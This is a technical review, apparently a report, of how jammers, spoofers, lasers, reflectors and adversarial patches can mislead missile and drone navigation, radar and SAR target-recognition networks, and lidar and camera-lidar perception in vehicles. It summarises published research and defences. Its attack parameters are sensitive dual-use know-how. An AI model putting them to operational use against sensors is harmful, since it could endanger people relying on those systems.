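TERCOM's altimeter uses radio, so a jammer can hide its echoes and a repeater can return false ones. But the altimeter's antenna points downward, which makes it hard to interfere with from a distance. Suppose a missile flies at an altitude of 100 metres and a speed of 240 metres per second, with an altimeter beam 60 degrees wide. The beam covers a patch of ground about 115 metres across, so a jammer on the ground stays inside it for about half a second. If the height profile is 10 kilometres long, the jammer spoils roughly 1% of it. A powerful jammer could also interfere from outside the main beam, where the antenna is less sensitive, and would then spoil more of the profile.

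A few false heights are unlikely to shift the calculated position much. They increase the average difference by a similar amount everywhere on the map, so the true position usually remains the best match. To produce a particular false position, an enemy would have to imitate the terrain of another place for kilometres, which would take a coordinated line of repeaters under the missile's flight path.

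A camera transmits nothing, and radio noise does not change its picture. A laser can dazzle it, but only with a clear line to the lens, so a laser used against a downward-facing camera must be near the drone's route. While the laser is on the camera, the drone loses map fixes and continues on inertial navigation. Visual odometry may also fail because it uses the same images. A smoke screen has a similar effect and can cover a larger area. Either measure would do more harm near the target than early in the flight, when the drone still has time to get another fix.

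### Altering the ground

An enemy could also cover landmarks or build false ones. This physically attacks the scene rather than spoofing the sensor, but it can have the same effect on navigation.

Hiding a place from a system like DSMAC would take a lot of work. In the earlier example, 75% of the cells agreed at the true position, and 56% agreed at the best wrong position. An enemy would have to reverse a random 38% of the cells to lower the true match to 56%. In Ye and colleagues' example, a single drone image covers about 4 hectares, so reversing 38% of it would mean altering about 1.5 hectares of ground. The missile also combines several frames, and the enemy may not know which scenes the planners chose. Producing a match at a particular false position would be harder still, because the altered ground would have to resemble another part of the map.

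A neural network may be much easier to deceive. Researchers can calculate a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, that causes a large error even though it covers only a small part of the image. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which Nemcovsky and colleagues put such patches in front of a visual odometry system, in simulation and in the real world. The patches stayed in fixed positions while the camera moved, and caused severe errors in the estimated distance travelled. The attack therefore worked over a sequence of images from different angles, as it would have to against a moving drone.

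Causing an error is easier than choosing its direction. The same paper notes that some earlier attacks on drones' neural networks only pushed the output as far as possible from the correct one, so the attacker could not control the result. Its own method is meant to give the attacker that control by using several patches and calculating where they should appear in the camera's view, but it requires full knowledge of the drone's network. An enemy could conceivably get this from a computer recovered from a wrecked drone, though the next version may use a different network.

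Both attacks targeted civilian or laboratory systems, and neither involved matching an image with a map. All the accuracy figures for map matching come from flights or simulations without an opponent. The closest thing to a decoy test is the accident with the snow near Denver. It suggests that false buildings could delay a position fix, but that a system can recover by collecting evidence over more ground. To lead that system to a chosen false location, an enemy would have to reproduce the shapes and spacing of many buildings. The system detected between 30 and 133 buildings on each of the seven flights.

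A defender has access to much of the ground that an attacking drone flies over, because it controls that territory. The drone is protected by the size of the territory and the defender's uncertainty about the route. This protection is weakest around a fixed target such as a fuel depot, where the last few kilometres of the route are easier to predict. Russia already paints zebra-like stripes on some vehicles, according to Euromaidan Press, but experts think the stripes are meant to confuse target recognition, not navigation.

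### Is camera navigation immune to jamming?

Yuan, Dai and colleagues (2025) write in *SWA-PF* that vision-based positioning has "immunity to electromagnetic interference". This is true of radio jammers, which cannot affect the position estimate through a camera, but not of lasers, since light is also electromagnetic. Their system had errors below 10 metres on drone flights at heights of 100 to 500 metres, mainly over university campuses in Hangzhou.

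Radio interference can still harm camera navigation indirectly, because many systems need a rough position before they can search the map. The network of Xiao and colleagues searches within 512 metres of the last known position. In the PX4 experiments, undetected spoofing moved the estimated position by about 1 metre per second. At that rate, the estimate would be more than 512 metres off after about eight and a half minutes, and a drone that switched to its camera then would search the wrong part of the map. Jamming could have the same effect, at a speed that depends on how fast the drone's inertial estimate drifts.

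A larger search area reduces this weakness. Terlizzi and Fathian's system needs no compass heading and can start with an error of several kilometres. But in the smallest of the three areas, it needed about 49 images on average before its estimate became stable, which could take up to about four minutes with images at most 5 seconds apart. A drone can avoid this delay by matching images to the map from the start of the flight instead of waiting for GPS to fail. Comparing the resulting position with GPS may also expose a spoofer.

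### Magnetic navigation

Magnetic navigation could help a drone over the sea or in thick cloud, where it may lack useful terrain or a view of the ground. Rocks in the Earth's crust cause small local variations in the magnetic field, and an aircraft can compare its measurements of them with a stored map to find its position. The compasses that Russia has begun to fit to Geran drones give only a heading.

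According to the Belfer Center paper, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and MIT Lincoln Laboratory have demonstrated magnetic navigation on aircraft. Jamming it from a distance would be hard because the field of a magnet or coil weakens with the cube of the distance. The method still lacks a detailed public magnetic map of the world, and the paper's accuracy figure of about 95 metres is a design target from a simulation, not a flight result.

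## What can a jammer make a learned radar target recogniser report?

A radar transmits a pulse and measures what comes back. An enemy within range can receive the pulse and send back noise or an altered copy. Noise mostly makes a radar miss targets, while a copy can make it report targets that do not exist. In simulations, a few extra reflections can also cause a neural network that classifies radar targets to name the wrong vehicle, but researchers have yet to publish a demonstration on a real radar.

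### From echo to detection

A radar measures the distance to a target by the delay of its echo. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond and the pulse travels out and back, so each microsecond of delay corresponds to 150 metres of distance. A long pulse carries more energy but blurs the measurement, because a 20-microsecond echo is spread over 3 kilometres. Many radars therefore sweep the frequency during the pulse and compare the received signal with a stored copy, much as a GPS receiver does with its code. This comparison, called matched filtering, compresses the echo into a short peak. If the 20-microsecond pulse sweeps across 10 megahertz, the peak is only about 15 metres wide, and its power relative to the noise improves by up to a factor of 200, or 23 dB.

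The radar must then decide which peaks are targets. A fixed threshold works badly because noise and reflections from the ground vary, so many radars adapt the threshold to keep a constant false-alarm rate (CFAR). For each small step in distance, called a cell, the processor averages the power in the neighbouring cells and multiplies the average by a fixed factor. It skips the cells right next to the one it is testing, since they may contain part of the same echo. If the noise is random, the factor for *N* neighbours and a false-alarm probability of *P* per cell is

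α = N × (P^(−1/N) − 1)

With 16 neighbours and one false alarm per million cells, α is about 22. The table shows how noise jamming affects such a detector when the echo fluctuates randomly from one look to the next and has an average power of 100 times the unjammed noise.

| Noise power, including jamming | Threshold | Chance of detecting the echo | False alarms per million cells |
|---|---|---|---|
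| 1 | 22 | 81% | 1 |
| 10 | 220 | 15% | 1 |
| 100 | 2,200 | 0.02% | 1 |

The jammer makes targets disappear without filling the screen with false ones. An operator can still see the attack because the measured noise level rises. The rise is strongest when the antenna points at the jammer, which reveals the jammer's direction.

### Why a radar burns through at close range

The radar's signal spreads out on its way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on its way back. Each trip weakens it with the square of the distance, so the echo weakens with the fourth power. The jammer's signal makes only one trip. If the target carries the jammer at a distance *R* from the radar,

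echo ∝ 1/R⁴, jamming ∝ 1/R², and therefore J/S ∝ R²

Halving the distance makes the echo 16 times stronger and the jamming 4 times stronger, so the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) falls by 6 dB. Suppose J/S is 40 dB at 50 kilometres and the radar can detect the target once J/S falls to 20 dB. That is a 100-fold drop, so the radar detects the target, or "burns through" the jamming, at a tenth of the distance, 5 kilometres. A missile seeker closing at 300 metres per second would then have about 17 seconds left to steer.

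If a separate aircraft jams from a fixed distance while the target approaches, the jamming power reaching the radar stays constant and J/S falls by 12 dB each time the target's distance from the radar halves.

Radars that keep changing frequency have made noise jamming less effective unless the jammer is very powerful, according to the survey *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025). The jammer cannot predict the next frequency, so it has to cover the whole band. If that band is 50 times as wide as the radar's signal, only 2% of the jammer's power gets through the radar's filter, a loss of 17 dB.

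### Recording the pulse and sending it back

Deceptive jamming needs less power. The jammer stores the radar's pulse in a digital radio frequency memory and replays it with a different delay, strength or frequency. Calatrava and colleagues point out that the false echo only has to pass the detection threshold and need not be stronger than the real one. The matched filter also helps the jammer, because it compresses an accurate copy of the pulse just as it compresses a real echo.

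A replay that is 10 microseconds late puts a false target 1.5 kilometres behind the jammer. A small change in frequency imitates the Doppler shift of a moving object. The jammer can also place false targets in other directions by timing its replays to the sweep of the radar's beam.

False targets can hide real ones from a CFAR detector. If one of the 16 neighbouring cells contains a false echo 1,000 times as strong as the noise, the average rises from 1 to about 63 times the noise power, and the threshold rises to about 1,400 times. A real echo 100 times as strong as the noise then goes undetected. Some detectors discard the strongest neighbours to prevent this.

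A jammer can also drag an existing track away from its target. A tracking radar looks for the next echo only in a short window around the expected distance, called the range gate. The jammer first returns a strong copy with almost no delay. The radar turns down its gain, which weakens the true echo, and the gate settles on the copy. The jammer then increases the delay steadily, so that after *t* seconds

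false distance = true distance + v × t

At a speed *v* of 150 metres per second, the gate is 1.5 kilometres off after ten seconds. If the jammer then switches off, the radar has nothing in its gate and must search again. A GPS spoofer can take over a receiver's tracking loops in much the same way.

A radar can check whether a target's Doppler shift agrees with its change in distance, so a careful jammer falsifies both. The radar can also change each pulse so that a copy of the previous one no longer matches. Some jammers counter this by recording part of a pulse and replaying it while the rest is still arriving. Some radars respond by varying the code within each pulse.

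None of these attacks requires the radar to use a neural network. A successful replay causes a silent failure, because the radar reports an ordinary target and its noise level need not rise.

### How a network recognises a vehicle in a radar image

An ordinary radar cannot make a detailed picture of a vehicle because its beam is too wide. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, the beam from a 1-metre antenna is about 300 metres wide 10 kilometres away. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) solves this by transmitting pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite, recording the echoes and combining them in phase, as if one very long antenna had received them. To separate details 30 centimetres apart at 10 kilometres, it must collect echoes along about 500 metres of its path.

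The brightness of each pixel in the resulting image depends on the strength of the echo from one patch of ground. Metal corners appear bright, and a vehicle casts a dark shadow where it blocks the pulses. SAR works at night and through cloud and smoke. The company ICEYE was operating 48 SAR satellites in June 2025, according to Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) in *SAIPAS*. They note that people find the images hard to interpret, so users are likely to depend on software.

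In a typical recognition system, a CFAR detector finds bright spots in a large radar image. A network then receives a small image of each spot and chooses a vehicle type from a fixed list. If noise jamming hides a vehicle from the detector, the network receives no image of it and so cannot misidentify it. Weaker jamming may leave a grainy image, and the network still has to choose a type, perhaps with a high confidence score.

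Much of the public research uses MSTAR, a set of radar images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released in the 1990s. It shows ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and a bulldozer. In the standard test, networks train on 3,671 images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and are tested on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks identify about 99% of the test vehicles correctly.

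### Networks that recognise the ground

The 99% figure is misleading. Lemeire and colleagues point out that all the MSTAR images of each vehicle type show the same scene from different directions, so a network can learn to recognise the ground instead of the vehicle. Researchers have warned about this since 2004. Shaya (*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, 2026) measured the effect with a modern network and repeated the test on ATRNet-STAR, a much larger set of images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in several settings. Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, images with the vehicle blanked out, and images that showed only the vehicle.

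| Test | Whole image | Vehicle blanked out | Only the vehicle | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, a network identified the missing vehicle almost three times out of four from a frame of bare ground 16 pixels wide. In new scenes the ground misled the network, and Shaya raised accuracy by 8 percentage points by removing the ground. More radar data did not fix the problem, as SARATR-X, a network pre-trained on about 180,000 SAR images, relied on the background even more and identified 79.2% of the blanked-out MSTAR vehicles.

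These were measured radar images without any jamming, so accuracy in new scenes was low even without enemy interference. Accuracy also fell when the viewing angle changed. It averaged 57% when the nearest training images came from an angle 15 degrees away, and 26% when they came from 45 degrees away. Shaya kept the amount of training data small and fixed in that test, so a military system with a fuller library should do better.

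A jammer might be able to change the network's answer by creating false echoes on the ground around a vehicle, even if the vehicle's own echo stayed intact. In an earlier MSTAR experiment that Shaya describes, removing the background from the test images cut a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, and hiding the vehicle cut it to 27%. These studies did not test false echoes in the background, and replacing a uniform field with false echoes is a different change from blanking it out.

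### Reflectors, coatings and added echoes in simulation

Several teams have simulated changes that someone could make at the scene. Lemeire and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, which are made of three metal plates at right angles and send a radar pulse back towards its source. Reflectors do not transmit, so engineers class them as passive jamming. The results are also relevant to active jamming, because a transmitter that replayed each pulse at the right moment could create a similar bright point in the image.

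The team calculated the echo of each reflector, passed it through the same processing that forms a SAR image, and added the result to measured MSTAR images. A program then searched for the positions and angles that caused the most errors. Four reflectors on and around the vehicle fooled AConvNet, a network designed for SAR, 69.1% of the time. Each reflector responds over about 90 degrees, so four can cover every direction, and the attacker did not need to know the radar's viewing direction. But the attacker needed full knowledge of the network and the radar's technical specifications. The team also tried only to cause a wrong answer, not a particular one.

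In *SAR-AE-SFP*, Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024) used simulation to lower the reflectivity of parts of a three-dimensional vehicle model towards that of the surrounding ground, as a radar-absorbing coating might. A network's accuracy on the T-72 fell from 100% to 16.67%, or 6 of 36 views, and on the BRDM-2 scout car it fell to zero. The network still recognised the BTR-60 armoured carrier in every view. Random changes in reflectivity had little or no effect on any of the six vehicles, so the effect depended on choosing the changes carefully.

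The effect on the T-72 also depended on viewing direction. Across ten networks, the attack succeeded 84% of the time over the most favourable 60 degrees and 48% over the least favourable. These networks were trained only on simulated images taken one degree apart. A network trained on such narrow data is probably easier to fool than one trained on varied measurements, so the T-72 result is weak evidence about a real recogniser.

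An attacker is unlikely to have the enemy's network or its training images. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, studied an attacker who can only simulate radar images of its own vehicles. They used the simulations to choose three artificial echoes for each image, then added them to measured images. The altered images fooled four networks 26% of the time on average, and 35% with a refined method. These rates are probably a better guide to what an enemy could do than the 69.1% for an attacker with full knowledge, although the two studies used different data and different numbers of echoes.

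### Changing the pixels

Attacks that alter the finished image succeed more often, but they are further from what a jammer can do. In their main experiment, Peng and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 6% of the brightness range, using images from SAMPLE, a US Air Force dataset that pairs 1,345 measured images with simulated ones. When the attacker trained a substitute network on the same measured images as the victim, the best attack's success rate averaged about 80% across eleven networks. When the attacker had only simulated images, the best rate with the same kind of substitute was 42.5%, and a different substitute with a refined method raised it to about 58%.

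Random noise of the same strength fooled the networks less than 0.2% of the time, which suggests that weak noise jamming alone would not make a recogniser name the wrong vehicle. However, the team had trained the networks on all the measured images, including those they then attacked, which may have made the networks look more resistant to noise than they would be in use.

In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) warped the image slightly instead of changing its brightness, and moved the background more than the vehicle. When the attacker had full knowledge of each network, the attack succeeded 78.62% of the time on average across eight networks. They say doing this physically "remains challenging" and suggest deceptive jamming as a possible route.

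Each pixel in a SAR image combines echoes from many pulses, so a jammer must keep its replays in phase with the radar along the whole flight path. Adding a bright point is easier than darkening a pixel, which requires cancelling a real echo with an opposite wave. To remove 90% of the echo's power, the jammer must keep its phase error within about 18 degrees, which is 1.5 millimetres of path at a wavelength of 3 centimetres. A calculated pattern that brightens some pixels and darkens others is therefore much harder to transmit than a few false reflections.

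Tests that add noise to finished images may also fail to reproduce the effects of jamming. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes adding random noise to MSTAR images to imitate real conditions. A jammer's noise would enter before the radar combines the echoes into an image, and could look different in that image.

### An attack on a cognitive radar's jamming recogniser

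A cognitive radar adapts its transmissions to what it receives. Some designs use a neural network to identify the type of jamming, so that the radar can select a suitable countermeasure. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) described an attack on this kind of network, which classifies jamming rather than targets. The attacker adds a weak, calculated signal to its ordinary jamming, causing the network to misclassify the jamming.

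The team simulated ten types of jamming, including dense false targets and noise, against a radar with a 20-microsecond pulse. Nine networks of different designs each identified more than 98% of the signals correctly. The attacker calculated an extra signal using one network and tested it on the others, without access to their internal values. The added signal, at most 5% of full scale, caused errors 67% of the time on average, compared with 56.65% for the best earlier method. The rate fell to 43% when the attacker's network processed the signal step by step and the victim was a transformer, a design that compares all parts of the signal at once.

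The added signal did not weaken the jamming. After matched filtering, the strongest false target had the same power with the added signal as without it, and the background between the false targets rose by 5.8 dB, a factor of 3.8. Xing and colleagues consider this rise within the tolerance of CFAR detection. A CFAR threshold would keep the false-alarm rate steady, but if that background were stronger than the receiver's own noise, the threshold would rise by the same factor. This would help the jammer by hiding some weak targets, but it could also alert an operator who watches the noise level.

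Each added signal took 0.8 seconds to calculate, 40,000 times the length of the pulse. The researchers concede that this is too slow for the microsecond reactions of electronic warfare. A jammer would have to prepare its signals in advance, which is harder if the radar keeps changing its pulse. The experiment also did not simulate how the radar would respond to a wrong label. The radar could choose the wrong countermeasure and lose its track, or the label could make no difference if the same countermeasure worked against both types of jamming.

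### What has anyone tried with a real transmitter?

Deceptive jamming of conventional radars is an established military technique, although armed forces publish little about how often it succeeds. Lemeire and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that nobody had physically demonstrated an attack on a learned recogniser of SAR images. The studies above mix real and simulated material in different ways.

| Study | Real | Simulated |
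|---|---|---|
| Lemeire and colleagues | Radar images of the vehicles | Reflectors and their echoes |
| Cui and colleagues | Nothing | Vehicles, coatings and radar |
| Peng and colleagues | Radar images under attack | Pixel changes and added echoes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Radar images | Bending of the images |
| Xing and colleagues | Nothing | Radar pulses, jamming and noise |

Xing and colleagues simulated their signals because records of real radar engagements are secret, and they leave tests on radio hardware to future work. Armed forces may have run such tests without publishing them.

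To place a false vehicle at a chosen spot in a SAR image, a jammer would also need to know how its distance from the moving radar changes from pulse to pulse, which is already known in these simulations. Calatrava and colleagues describe methods in which several receivers on the ground locate the radar by comparing when each pulse reaches them. They call jamming a SAR inherently difficult because the false echoes must stay coherent for so long. Reflectors avoid that problem because they return the radar's own pulse with the correct timing.

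A convincing trial would fly a SAR past a vehicle with reflectors or a repeater beside it, and compare the network's output with its output for the bare vehicle and for the same equipment in random positions. The trial would also need ground that does not appear in the training images. Otherwise the network might identify the vehicle correctly from the ground around it, as networks have done with MSTAR images in which the vehicle was blanked out.

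## Can a lidar be deceived, and does adding a camera help?

A lidar measures distance with pulses of laser light, and a second laser can make it report objects that are not there or miss real ones. Researchers have done both to commercial car sensors, in one case from up to 50 metres away. Adding a camera tends to make a neural network harder to deceive, but other researchers have defeated networks that use both sensors by altering only what the camera sees.

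### Distance from the return time of light

Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, describe how a typical lidar works. It fires a short infrared pulse in a known direction and records the time. Part of the light scatters back from whatever it hits, and a photodetector turns it into an electrical signal. The distance is

R = ½ × c × (t₁ − t₀)

where t₀ is the time of firing, t₁ is the time of return and c is the speed of light. Each metre of distance adds 6.7 nanoseconds to the round trip, so an echo from 30 metres away returns after 200 nanoseconds. The sensor repeats the measurement in thousands of directions, often by rotating, and the results form a point cloud, a list of positions in three dimensions.

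A lidar's echoes are faint. Suppose a lidar fires a 10-watt pulse at a dark wall 50 metres away, and the wall scatters back 10% of the light. A receiver with an opening of 5 square centimetres collects about 64 billionths of a watt. If someone 50 metres away points a 1-watt laser at the sensor, and the beam is 10 centimetres wide when it arrives, the same opening collects about 64 thousandths of a watt. The jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) is a million to one, or 60 dB. The receiver is much less sensitive to light from the side, but this margin is large enough that the laser can also affect measurements well to either side of it.

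### Adding points and removing them

A lidar treats any pulse it receives as an echo of the one it has just fired, so an attacker can spoof it by sending false pulses. If a false pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after firing, the sensor records a point 15 metres away in the direction it was facing, wherever the pulse came from. To fake a convincing object, the attacker has to know the sensor's firing order and time each pulse to about a nanosecond, since an error of that size moves the point by 15 centimetres.

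Removing an object takes less precision. A lidar with a range of 100 metres records echoes for 667 nanoseconds after each pulse it fires. If an attacker's pulses arrive more than once every 667 nanoseconds, every measurement contains at least one, and the sensor records points at random distances. Researchers call this a high-frequency removal attack and class it as spoofing, but it works like jamming because it hides the real echoes. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) proposes a neural network to restore the lost scene. It warns that the remaining points are close to pure noise and that a car may fail to detect pedestrians.

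Lidar software commonly deletes isolated points because rain and dust cause them. A removal attack can also produce such points, and deleting them may leave an empty area that looks like a clear road. The sensor's raw output shows obvious interference, but the filtered data that reach the object detector can show no sign of it.

### From 200 false points to a sector of 80 degrees

*A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) traces low-cost lidar spoofing to 2015 and describes a 2017 attack on the Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating sensor that became the usual test target. In 2019 a team found spoofing difficult because the neural network that processed the sensor's data did not recognise a crude cluster of false points as an obstacle. The team then calculated which points would deceive the network and claimed a success rate of 75%. According to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging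 Cyber-Physical World* (2021), this method could place a false obstacle 2 to 8 metres in front of a car running Baidu's Apollo.

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reported that its spoofer could reliably add at most 200 points to a VLP-16 scan. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2024 the best laser attack could falsify 99% of the points in a sector 83 degrees wide, or about 7,000 points. At that density a full turn contains about 30,000 points, so the 200 points of 2020 were less than 1% of a scan. The removal attack could erase nearly every point across 80 degrees.

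As attackers became able to spoof more points, the network's particular weaknesses became less important. An attacker limited to 200 points had to choose them to exploit those weaknesses, but 7,000 points are enough to fake a whole wall. A conventional detector that did not check whether the points were real would also report the wall.

Jin and colleagues used radio instead of light to interfere with lidars. Their transmitter, tested on five commercial models, induced false signals in the sensor's wiring. It added more than 16,000 points to a VLP-16 scan, compared with fewer than 3,000 for the best laser attack at the same rotation speed. It could also hide an object from 5 metres away, or trigger the sensor's fault protection, which shut the sensor down until someone restarted it but at least made the failure visible. The short range makes this method more relevant to a parked or slow vehicle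 than to a drone in flight.

A mirror can produce similar errors without transmitting anything. If a pulse bounces off a mirror, hits an object and returns the same way, the lidar places the object behind the mirror, at the distance to the mirror plus the distance from the mirror to the object. A mirror tilted towards the sky sends the pulse away and leaves a gap in the lidar's data. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tried both with about $60 worth of mirrors on a test vehicle running Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, and the false points could trigger emergency braking. Strictly, this changes the scene rather than interfering with the sensor. The pulses are the lidar's own, so a check for foreign light would not detect the attack.

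### What timing randomisation and coded pulses changed

Newer lidars are harder to spoof. Of the nine models listed in *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), the three oldest, Velodyne sensors from 2016 and 2017, fire at predictable times, while five of the six from 2019 to 2021 vary the timing at random. A spoofer must predict the next shot to control the distance of its false points. If the firing time varies by 100 nanoseconds, the points scatter over 15 metres and no longer form a wall.

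Random timing is much less effective against a removal attack, which only has to fill each measurement with false pulses. To counter removal attacks, some manufacturers add a fingerprint to the pulse, for example by sending two flashes with a particular gap between them, and the receiver ignores light without that fingerprint. Nagata and colleagues considered this promising against both kinds of attack.

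In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) designed an adaptive removal attack that they report can work even on recent lidars with fingerprinting. As in satellite navigation, a code that prevents forgery does not prevent jamming. An attacker could also receive each coded pulse and immediately send it back, as in meaconing. The copy would carry the right signature but arrive no sooner than an echo from the attacker's own position, so it could only create false points at that distance or beyond.

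### Hitting a sensor that moves

To affect a passing vehicle, the attacker has to keep a narrow beam on a sensor a few centimetres across. If the beam is 10 centimetres wide at 50 metres, an aiming error of 0.06 degrees moves its centre 5 centimetres off the sensor. To follow a car crossing the line of sight at 60 kilometres per hour at that distance, the laser has to turn at about 19 degrees per second. The car moves 17 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, so the aiming system has to predict its motion as well as follow it.

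Earlier tests on moving vehicles were run at about 5 kilometres per hour or less. Sato and colleagues built a system for higher speeds and longer distances, which detects and tracks the lidar, aims automatically and sends the false pulses. Their removal test on a vehicle fitted with Autoware was still run at 5 kilometres per hour, at night on a private road. According to *Real AV LiDAR Attack*, the project's web page, they chose that speed to avoid damaging the facilities, so it is not the attack's upper limit.

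### SLAMSpoof and the estimated position

Many robots also use lidar to work out where they are. Their software compares each new scan with the previous one or with a stored map, and looks for the movement T that makes the two fit best:

minimise Σ |T(pᵢ) − qᵢ|²

Here pᵢ is a point in the new scan and qᵢ is the nearest point in the old scan or the map. This method is called scan matching. The common programs for it use conventional geometry, not neural networks.

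Scan matching is reliable where there are distinct shapes on all sides, but less so beside a long, plain wall. The scan shows how far the robot is from the wall, but sliding the scan along the wall hardly changes the fit, so the robot's estimated position in that direction may depend on a single doorway or lamp post. Nagata and colleagues scored each place on a route, with higher scores where the points that matter most to the match lie close together, within the sector that one laser can affect. In simulation, the removal attack caused an average position error of 1.1 metres when the spoofer was placed at random and 14.1 metres when it was placed by their method.

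They then tested the attack, SLAMSpoof, outdoors from up to 50 metres away on a ground vehicle with a Velodyne VLP-32c. The table gives the typical error in the path each program calculated.

| Positioning program | Removing points | Adding points |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The paper's headline figure of at least 4.2 metres therefore applies only to removing points. Even the smallest error is far more than the 0.29 metres at which a car on a local road touches its lane line. Adding points had worked better in simulation, but the real spoofer could control only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 layers.

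Two choices made the outdoor test easier for the attacker. The researchers limited the lidar's range to 50 metres, a quarter of its rated 200, which left fewer distant shapes to match. They also assumed that the vehicle finds its position by lidar alone, without inertial sensors or satellite navigation.

### D-SLAMSpoof and the inertial cross-check

SLAMSpoof depends on open places with few features. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, the same group (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) designed a second attack for streets and buildings and tested it on three positioning programs. Two of them, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, already combine lidar with inertial measurements.

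The new attack adds a flat or right-angled wall and moves it towards and away from the sensor. The errors from a wall of this shape all shift the position estimate in the same direction. Like an innovation test, scan matching has a limit, and it ignores pairs of points further apart than that. A wall that moves slightly less than this limit between scans stays in the calculation and causes the largest error it can. When the limit was 1 metre and the lidar made about ten scans a second, the attack worked best when the wall moved at 9.8 metres per second. With a limit of half a metre, the best speed was 4.9 metres per second.

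In simulations at 100 places along each of three recorded routes, the attack caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials. A stationary, curved wall did so in 22.8%. In an indoor test with a real laser and a VLP-16, the success rate was close to 100% for all three programs. That rate comes from running each program 100 times on each recording with different random starting values, so it measures how reliably the recorded interference misled the software, not how often a laser would succeed in new places.

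Using inertial data did not prevent these errors in FAST-LIO2 and GLIM. ISD-SLAM, a defence by Nagata and colleagues, did better by keeping a separate inertial estimate and comparing it with the lidar's. It calculates a weighted sum of the differences in direction and speed. If the sum passes a threshold, ISD-SLAM discards the lidar position, continues on inertial sensors and restarts scan matching once the attack ends. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct (precision of 0.96), and it caught 97% of the errors it should have (recall of 0.97).

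The team set the weights on one course and tested them on others, but admits that choosing weights for an unknown course remains difficult. The defence also works best against short attacks. A vehicle with wheel sensors can measure its speed for some time without lidar, while the speed estimate of a drone that relies on accelerometers drifts much sooner.

### Early and late fusion

A camera could expose a false lidar object, because a laser that adds points to the lidar data does not normally add a matching object to the camera image. According to Guesmi and Shafique, combining sensors relies on the assumption that at least one will usually be reliable. Whether the camera helps depends on how the system combines data from the two sensors.

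*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of combining camera and lidar data. In early fusion, the software converts the lidar points into a depth image that lines up with the photograph. Each pixel has five values: three for colour, one for depth and one for the distance to the nearest real lidar point. A single network processes all five. In late fusion, one network extracts features from the photograph and another from the lidar data, and shared final layers combine the features to find the objects.

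"Late fusion" can also mean that each sensor produces its own list of objects and a written rule merges them. An attacker who deceives one sensor can then hide a vehicle if the rule accepts only objects that both sensors report, or create a phantom if it accepts objects that either one reports. A learned system has the same trade-off, but its handling of disagreements depends on training, usually on data in which the sensors agree.

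### Why the findings on fusion seem to conflict

Wang and colleagues built versions of YOLOv4, a widely used object detector, that used a camera, a lidar or both, and tested them on 202 scenes recorded by Waymo cars. They scored accuracy from 0 to 1, with lower scores for missing objects or reporting false ones. Without an attack, early fusion scored 0.361 and late fusion 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for the lidar alone. When the researchers altered one sensor's data, the fused versions generally remained more accurate than the version using only that sensor. Early fusion was much more accurate than late fusion when they altered the whole photograph, but the two differed little in the other tests.

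A year later, in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) attacked AVOD, a network that combines camera and lidar data to locate objects in three dimensions. They changed only the camera image, not the lidar data, yet AVOD missed 94% of the vehicles it had previously detected. They could also create false vehicles 89% of the time. A single calculated patch, pasted onto many different vehicles, hid 64% of them, while a patch of random noise hid none.

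AVOD relied mainly on the lidar. When Park and colleagues paired photographs with lidar data from different scenes, AVOD still placed 91% of the possible objects where the lidar indicated. Photographs had little influence in ordinary use, but a photograph designed to override the lidar could do so.

In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) used printable patches to extend the attack to six newer networks. A patch on the target object lowered the object's average confidence score from 0.728 to 0.156. A patch on the road, which could hide several objects at once, worked on only two of the six networks. In the physical test, the team photographed people crossing a road with a printed patch nearby and put the photographs into 30 recorded scenes, keeping the original lidar data. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

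| Study | Fused networks | What the researchers altered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Versions of YOLOv4, marking objects in the photograph | Pixels or lidar points | More accurate under attack than single-sensor versions |
| Park and colleagues | AVOD, placing objects in three dimensions | Pixels | 94% of detected vehicles disappeared |
| Cheng and colleagues | Six newer networks, placing objects in three dimensions | Patches in the photograph | Target's score fell by 79% on average |

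These results are compatible because Wang and colleagues asked whether a fused network was better than a single-sensor one, while the later teams asked whether they could defeat a fused network at all. Cheng and colleagues also tested a camera-only network, and the target's score fell by 90%, more than for any of the fused networks, which supports the view that a second sensor helps somewhat.

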